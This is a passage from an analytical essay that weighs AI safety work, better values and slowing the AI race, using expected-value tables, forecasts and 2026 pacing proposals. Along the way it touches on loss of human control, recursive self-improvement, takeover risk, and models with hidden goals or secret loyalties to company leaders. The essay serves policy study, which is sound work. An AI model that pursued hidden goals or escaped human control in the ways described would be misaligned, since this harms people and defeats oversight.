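MacAskill had argued against this picture one day earlier, in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which Forethought published on 21 January. He and Guive Assadi reject the idea that almost every future is either close to worthless or extremely good. One of their reasons is that different groups might divide the future's resources. If a tenth went to people who used them very well and the rest went to waste, the future would be worth about a tenth of the best one. They also point out that a permanent dictator could produce anything from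 a terrible society to an excellent one, depending on what they wanted.

Taylor and MacAskill say that their simplifications are too strong, but not all of them lower the result. They also assume that a future that passes all four tests is certain to be near-best. If the true chance were 50% at every date, all six values would be halved and their order would again stay the same. The estimates are more useful for listing what could go wrong and when than for measuring how much the future is worth.

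### Other surveys and forecasts

Nobody appears to have published any other estimate of how the value of surviving futures, or the probability of lock-in, depends on takeoff speed or competition. A few forecasts cover related questions.

Scott Alexander gives a much more optimistic personal view in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. If the first AIs that humans could no longer stop do not eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential. The 30% includes partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Some of these are catastrophes rather than bad surviving futures, so his figures imply a more than 70% chance that a surviving future keeps its potential.

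Keeping that potential requires less than reaching a near-best future, which explains some of the gap with Taylor's and MacAskill's figures. Alexander also worries less about coups, because he thinks things would probably go fine even after most successful coups, partly because most people would eventually live too far away in space for a dictator to control. In the Forethought estimates, by contrast, a world that fewer than 20 people control is worth nothing.

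Alexander does not say how the 30% would change with takeoff speed. He does estimate that the chance of doom would differ by 20 percentage points between a very good alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work, and a mediocre team rushed by its company. This estimate covers the combined effect of haste and neglect on survival, but not their effect on the worth of surviving.

The best survey evidence on how forecasts vary with the speed of AI progress is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). It reports forecasts made in May and June by a panel of AI experts, people with strong forecasting records and members of the public under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks.

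The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years, so the forecast leaves out a loss of control that kills no one and includes disasters that most people would survive. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt.

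The panel's forecast about democracy bears more directly on whose values prevail. The Economist Intelligence Unit currently classes two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without assuming anything about AI, the median expert expected that number to stay about the same until 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert saw roughly a 25% chance of four or more, and a 5% chance of five or more. Those who expected higher numbers thought AI would give governments better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression.

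This supports the idea that rapid progress could concentrate power, but a country's classification in 2040 does not determine its values a century later. The scenarios also describe how capable AI is by 2030, not how long takeoff lasts or how intensely rivals compete. AI could reach the rapid scenario's capabilities through several years of steady progress or through a sudden jump near the end of that period.

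In June and July, the same panel forecast some of AI's benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with 1.65 million if it is slow. The median expert also expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. But most groups expected average global life satisfaction, which was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, to reach only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advanced.

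These forecasts do not measure value given survival either. Life satisfaction in 2040 depends on how today's people and their children feel about their lives, but most of the value at stake in a lock-in may lie in the lives of people and digital minds that do not exist yet. A rapid takeoff could save a million lives a year by 2050 and still leave later generations with worse values than a slow takeoff would.

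## Choosing between safety work, better values and a slower race

MacAskill argues that far more of the future's worth could be lost to poor values than to catastrophe. His illustration in Forethought's *Better Futures* essays assumes an 80% chance of survival and a future that, if we survive, is worth 10% of the best feasible one. The expected value is then 8% of the best feasible. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Leaving survival at 80% but making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

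The ratio shrinks quickly as catastrophe becomes more likely. If value given survival stays at 10%, the ratio is 9 when the chance of survival is 50%, 3 when it is 25%, and 1 when it is 10%. MacAskill accepts that his argument does not work for people who think doom is very likely. The ratio also shrinks as surviving futures get better. With an 80% chance of survival, Taylor's estimate for 2027 (21%) gives a ratio of 15, and MacAskill's own (4.4%) gives 87.

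These ratios measure the size of the two problems, not how much anyone can do about them. Nobody knows how to make every surviving future perfect, so it is more useful to compare small improvements. In MacAskill's example, raising the value of the future given survival by one percentage point is worth as much as raising the chance of survival by eight points. Safety work is therefore the better choice if the same money and people would raise the chance of survival by more than eight times as many points as they would raise value given survival.

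MacAskill says it is much less clear how to make progress on values, and that his argument is most likely to fail here. But he expects the work to be neglected, because almost everybody wants to stay alive. He says Americans would together pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone, but few people would pay to prevent a subtle moral mistake thousands of years from now. Neglect makes it more likely that easy opportunities remain. It could also mean that people have looked and found little they could usefully do, although AI safety also looked hopeless to many people ten years ago.

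### What a shared cause changes

MacAskill compares survival and values as separate problems. If a race harms both, slowing it might improve both. The table starts with the raced world from the earlier two-world example and changes one or both factors to their levels in the paced world.

| What improves | Chance of survival | Value given survival | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | – |
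| Survival only | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| Value only | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.135 | 0.115 |

The separate gains add up to 0.065, so the other 0.05 of the combined gain comes from the interaction between them. Better values raise the worth of each surviving world, so they do more good when more worlds survive.

Technical safety research mostly raises the chance of survival. Some of it also protects values, since a method that finds hidden goals in a model could expose a secret loyalty to a company's leaders. Work on an AI's character or on laws against coups mostly improves the future if humanity survives. Slowing the race could help with both, because it gives safety researchers and everyone else more time.

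A race can also cancel part of the benefit of safety research. When safety research becomes 25% more productive in Gan's model, racing companies speed up and lose about a quarter of the gain. A fixed limit on their speed would prevent this.

MacAskill wants something close to a combination of these approaches. He hopes to reach "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions after careful thought. Someone who cares mainly about values therefore has a reason to support a slower race, as long as the slowdown does not itself put a few people in charge.

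### When a slowdown is worth the risk

Suppose a slowdown has a probability q of ending in a bad regime. People survive just as often as in a successful slowdown, but their futures are worth only 0.01. If the successful slowdown produces the paced world, its expected value is 0.135, and the bad regime's is 0.009 (0.9 × 0.01). The slowdown is better than racing if:

(1 − q) × 0.135 + q × 0.009 > 0.02

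This is true unless q exceeds about 91%. The limit is much lower if slowing down achieves less.

| What a successful slowdown achieves | Chance of survival | Value given survival | Highest q at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large improvement in both | 0.9 | 0.15 | 91% |
| Large improvement in survival only | 0.9 | 0.05 | 69% |
| Slight improvement in both | 0.5 | 0.06 | 40% |

All three rows use an assumed 60% chance that a race ends in catastrophe. Someone who puts that chance at 10% would expect a slowdown to help much less. If it raised survival from 0.9 to 0.95 and the value of a surviving future from 0.05 to 0.06, it would be worth attempting only if q, the chance that it produces a dictatorship, were below about 25%. People can therefore agree on q and still disagree about whether to attempt a slowdown.

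A race can also end in dictatorship. The value of 0.05 for raced worlds already includes that risk, and Taylor puts the chance of extreme concentration of power at 24% for a takeoff in 2027, without assuming any slowdown. So a q of 20% might be no worse than the risk from racing.

A slowdown could also collapse and leave developers racing with far more chips than before. Suppose the chance of survival then fell to 0.2, with value still at 0.05. The slight slowdown in the table would be worthwhile only if the chance of collapse were below 50%, even with no risk of a bad regime.

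Slowing the race also competes with work that is more likely to succeed. Making the large slowdown one percentage point more likely adds 0.00115 to expected value. Safety researchers could match that by raising the chance of survival in a raced world by 2.3 percentage points. To match a one-point increase in the chance of the slight slowdown, with q at zero, they would need to raise survival by only a fifth of a point.

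Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's creators give it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the risk of total catastrophe would be about 15% even if it did happen, but he considers every alternative worse. A small chance of success can still justify a lot of effort when the gain is this large, but only if the effort raises that chance.

### What people have proposed

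In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. IFP examined the letter's reasoning and found real evidence that companies are automating their research, but it found that the claims about danger, and about pacing as the right response, rest more on qualitative argument.

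In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He thinks an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside companies, then setting limits among companies in democracies, and finally seeking coordination with authoritarian governments.

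*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI without effective human control. Under one such limit, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. If takeoff involved four such models, the waits would add 8 to 12 months. The AI Futures Project thinks China would take about that long to catch up if the US stopped.

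The AI Futures Project and IFP have published their own proposals, and six companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The table compares the likely effects.

| Proposal | Takeoff speed | Rivalry | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | No change until governments use the tools | Inspections could reassure rivals | Depends on who controls the inspections |
| Amodei's legislation | Slower, with waits between much stronger models | Common limits in the US, and an effort to stay ahead of China | More time for debate, but today's leaders may stay in front |
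| AI Futures Project's domestic rules | Slower, by an amount that depends on the rule | Common limits in the US, though China might catch up | More time for debate, with some risk that officials misuse the rules |
| IFP's conditional pacing | No change until research crosses a danger threshold | A longer US lead | Avoids rules that a government could easily misuse |
| White House Accord | No limit | Companies gain as much as before from going faster | Audits might expose hidden goals, but nobody gets more time for debate |

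### Rules that limit speed

The AI Futures Project describes four rules that the US could impose on its own companies:

- Companies stop improving their best models for a while, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers.
- They use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish.
- They use AI for research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
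- They keep the existential risk they create below a ceiling, such as 1% a month, that outside assessors enforce.

It would start with the simplest rule and work towards the risk ceiling, choosing only one of the two in between.

The minimum for customers lowers the risk by limiting how much computing power companies can put into capabilities. Without it, Gan found that devoting 25% of computing power to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%, because racing companies put the rest into capabilities. If they also have to reserve 70% for customers, 5% remains for capabilities. At that share, Gan's formulas give a takeoff of about 33 months instead of 18 and a 40% chance of catastrophe, even if safety research stays at its original 5%. Raising the safety share to 25% would lower the risk further.

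The AI Futures Project expects some of the safety research to improve capabilities too, as much as spending another 5% of computing power on them would. With 10% effectively going to capabilities, takeoff would last about 28 months, and the risk would be 52% before counting the extra safety research. Companies might also look for loopholes, such as hiring an outside firm to generate training data with their own models and counting the work as serving a customer. To prevent this, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on what customers produce.

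Publishing the safety research means regulators don't have to distinguish it from capability research, which they often can't do. A company that labelled capability research as safety research would pay for all of it and share the results with its competitors. But companies might then keep their best methods out of safety experiments, making the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5%, allow some redactions and raise the minimum if this worked.

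The nine-month rule has the unusual advantage of having little effect if takeoff is slow. If capability doubles every year, the newest model is about 1.7 times as capable as a nine-month-old one. If it doubles every month, the newest model is 512 times as capable, so the rule would greatly slow research. The public would also get new models before companies could use them for research, making it harder for a company to gain a secret advantage over its own government.

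A risk ceiling would encourage companies to choose safer methods, not just slower ones, because a company could keep advancing if it had good evidence that its models were safe. But a monthly ceiling does not limit total risk. If each of three companies stayed at 1% a month, the total would be about 31% after a year and 60% after 30 months, so regulators would have to lower the ceiling during a long takeoff. The AI Futures Project admits that even 1% is enormous compared with aviation, where the limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight-hour.

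The ceiling also depends on judgement, so a government could use it to punish a company it disliked. A rule about shares of computing power is cruder, but it applies equally to everyone and makes favouritism easier to spot. Its main drawback is that most of the extra time comes early in takeoff, when the AI Futures Project thinks time is less valuable.

### Conditional pacing and the Accord

IFP wants governments to intervene only if automated research becomes dangerous. Governments would decide in advance which activities pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If research crossed a threshold, companies would get incentives to move chips and staff towards safety research, social resilience or products. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster under this system than it does today.

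In the meantime, IFP recommends 23 preparatory measures. These include better technology for checking how developers use their chips, and a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. Most of the measures would be useful even if research never became dangerous. IFP also warns that a government without a plan might respond to an accident with a much cruder measure, such as a ban on data centres.

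This approach requires less agreement about the future than an immediate slowdown does. Its weakness is timing, because people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, as METR and Anthropic already have. If capability doubled every month during a takeoff and officials took two months to settle such a dispute, the models would be four times as capable by the time anyone acted.

The White House Accord is less demanding of companies. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Trump called the agreement morally binding, but it creates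 no new legal requirements.

Its supporters disagree about what should come next. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as evidence that companies were taking responsibility. Audits could make each month of development safer. Even the fall to 53.6% in Gan's example would be substantial, but adding a limit on speed would achieve far more. The model does not estimate how well the Accord's audits would work.

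Companies can also slow down voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports one such case. One company's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule would, so a voluntary delay may do more good as an example that makes legislation look practical than by reducing the risk directly.

### Keeping a democratic lead

Many people who worry about AI still oppose a long slowdown because they fear an authoritarian victory. Amodei, for example, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposes slowing down while using export controls to keep China behind.

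The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies learn from American models and algorithms. China might also steal superhuman AI almost as soon as an American company built it, so time spent on security could leave the US with a bigger lead at the stage that matters most. If China came close to dominance anyway, the US could speed up again.

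This is a good case for a delay of up to about a year. The case for a longer delay is weaker unless China also slows down. Speeding up again would also be dangerous, because it would mean racing through the last part of takeoff, where Gan and the AI Futures Project both place most of the risk.

Taylor's estimates for 2027 give a rough idea of how much a slowdown could harm values. If it moved 20 percentage points of the chance of a decisive advantage from the US to China, extreme concentration would become about six points more likely. That is well below even the 40% limit for a slight slowdown. Someone who thinks any future under Chinese dominance would be nearly worthless would count all 20 points, which is still below 40%. But for someone who also thinks racing has only a 10% risk of catastrophe, the limit is 25%, and 20 points would be close to it.

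### Who writes the rules

A leading company that asks for limits on its industry invites suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

The suspicion is reasonable even if Amodei is sincere. If every company reduces its research by the same proportion, the leader stays in front. Anthropic might also be able to afford expensive assessments more easily than a new competitor could. Regulators could limit this problem by exempting small developers and giving outsiders a say in the rules. The AI Futures Project's Plan A goes further by having companies publish their research, so others can catch up.

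Amodei's proposal includes some protection against regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. He wants states to be able to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they follow federal rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both points but criticises Anthropic's wider strategy. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will push others to adopt them. Mowshowitz replies that such a leader also pushes others to build superintelligence faster, and that a company could set the same example from second place.

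A common limit might also conflict with competition law, because it requires rivals to agree. Gan argues that officials should distinguish agreements about the pace of research from agreements about prices or output. The two could overlap in practice, since companies that meet regularly to discuss safety could also discuss prices or output. That is a good reason for a government to set the limits instead.

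### If takeoff is slow anyway

People who doubt that superintelligence is near see little reason to slow AI development. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who does not believe that superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent and finds it hard even to discuss the question with people who do. Mowshowitz disagrees with Lee about AI but agrees that anyone who shares his doubts should oppose Plan A.

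People who doubt that AI progress will become very fast have less reason to oppose rules that take effect only if it does. In a slow takeoff, IFP's thresholds might never apply, and the nine-month rule would impose little burden. Such rules still have drawbacks, because they require auditors and official powers that a government could misuse. But they allow sceptics and worried people to agree on a policy without first agreeing on how fast AI will progress.

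Others doubt that anyone could enforce a slowdown. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said there was "zero chance" of one and that Elon Musk would never slow down. Musk has since responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, according to Karpf. But a company can praise a proposal without acting on it, and a limit would need inspectors and penalties to work.

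### What delay would cost

Slowing AI development could also delay medical cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, a one-year delay could lead to millions of deaths.

About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7% of everyone alive. If advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would still save more lives than it lost, counting only people now living, as long as it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Gan's best constant research share with a 12-month delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by 28 points, from 75% to 47%.

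Delay can pass this test even if the danger is much lower. In Gan's model, when the risk at full speed is 5%, the first month of delay lowers it by about 0.3 percentage points, while only 0.06% of the world's population dies in a month. This comparison assumes that safety research works as well as Gan supposes and that the catastrophe kills everyone. If AI took control but left people alive, fewer lives would be at stake, although the loss to the future could be just as great.

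An average also hides differences between people. Someone with a 10% chance of dying this year from a disease that AI might cure has much more to lose from waiting than a healthy 20-year-old. But for the long-run future, a short delay matters very little. If civilisation lasts a million years, starting its best period a year late shortens that period by about a millionth.

Some of AI's benefits could still spread during pacing. Companies that had to use 70% of their computing power to serve customers could bring existing AI to more hospitals and laboratories. IFP makes wider use of existing AI one of the main aims of pacing. Wider use would not replace a cure that only a stronger model could find, but it would mean that a slowdown sacrificed fewer benefits than switching the data centres off.

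Waiting also means more years of exposure to wars and pandemics. MacAskill's estimates imply that moving full automation of AI research from 2027 to 2035 adds about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of a non-AI catastrophe, or roughly 0.2 points a year. Taylor's imply a slightly smaller increase. If those figures are right, a year's delay would offset the added exposure even if it reduced AI risk only slightly.

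The yearly risk could be much higher while AI that can help design viruses is in wide use. IFP notes that current models can design working viral genomes, and a slowdown would leave people living with such models for longer before stronger AI could help defend against them. If the yearly risk were two percentage points, a five-year delay would add almost ten points. A long slowdown would therefore need serious work on vaccines, disease monitoring and safeguards against misuse, as well as on controlling the next generation of AI.
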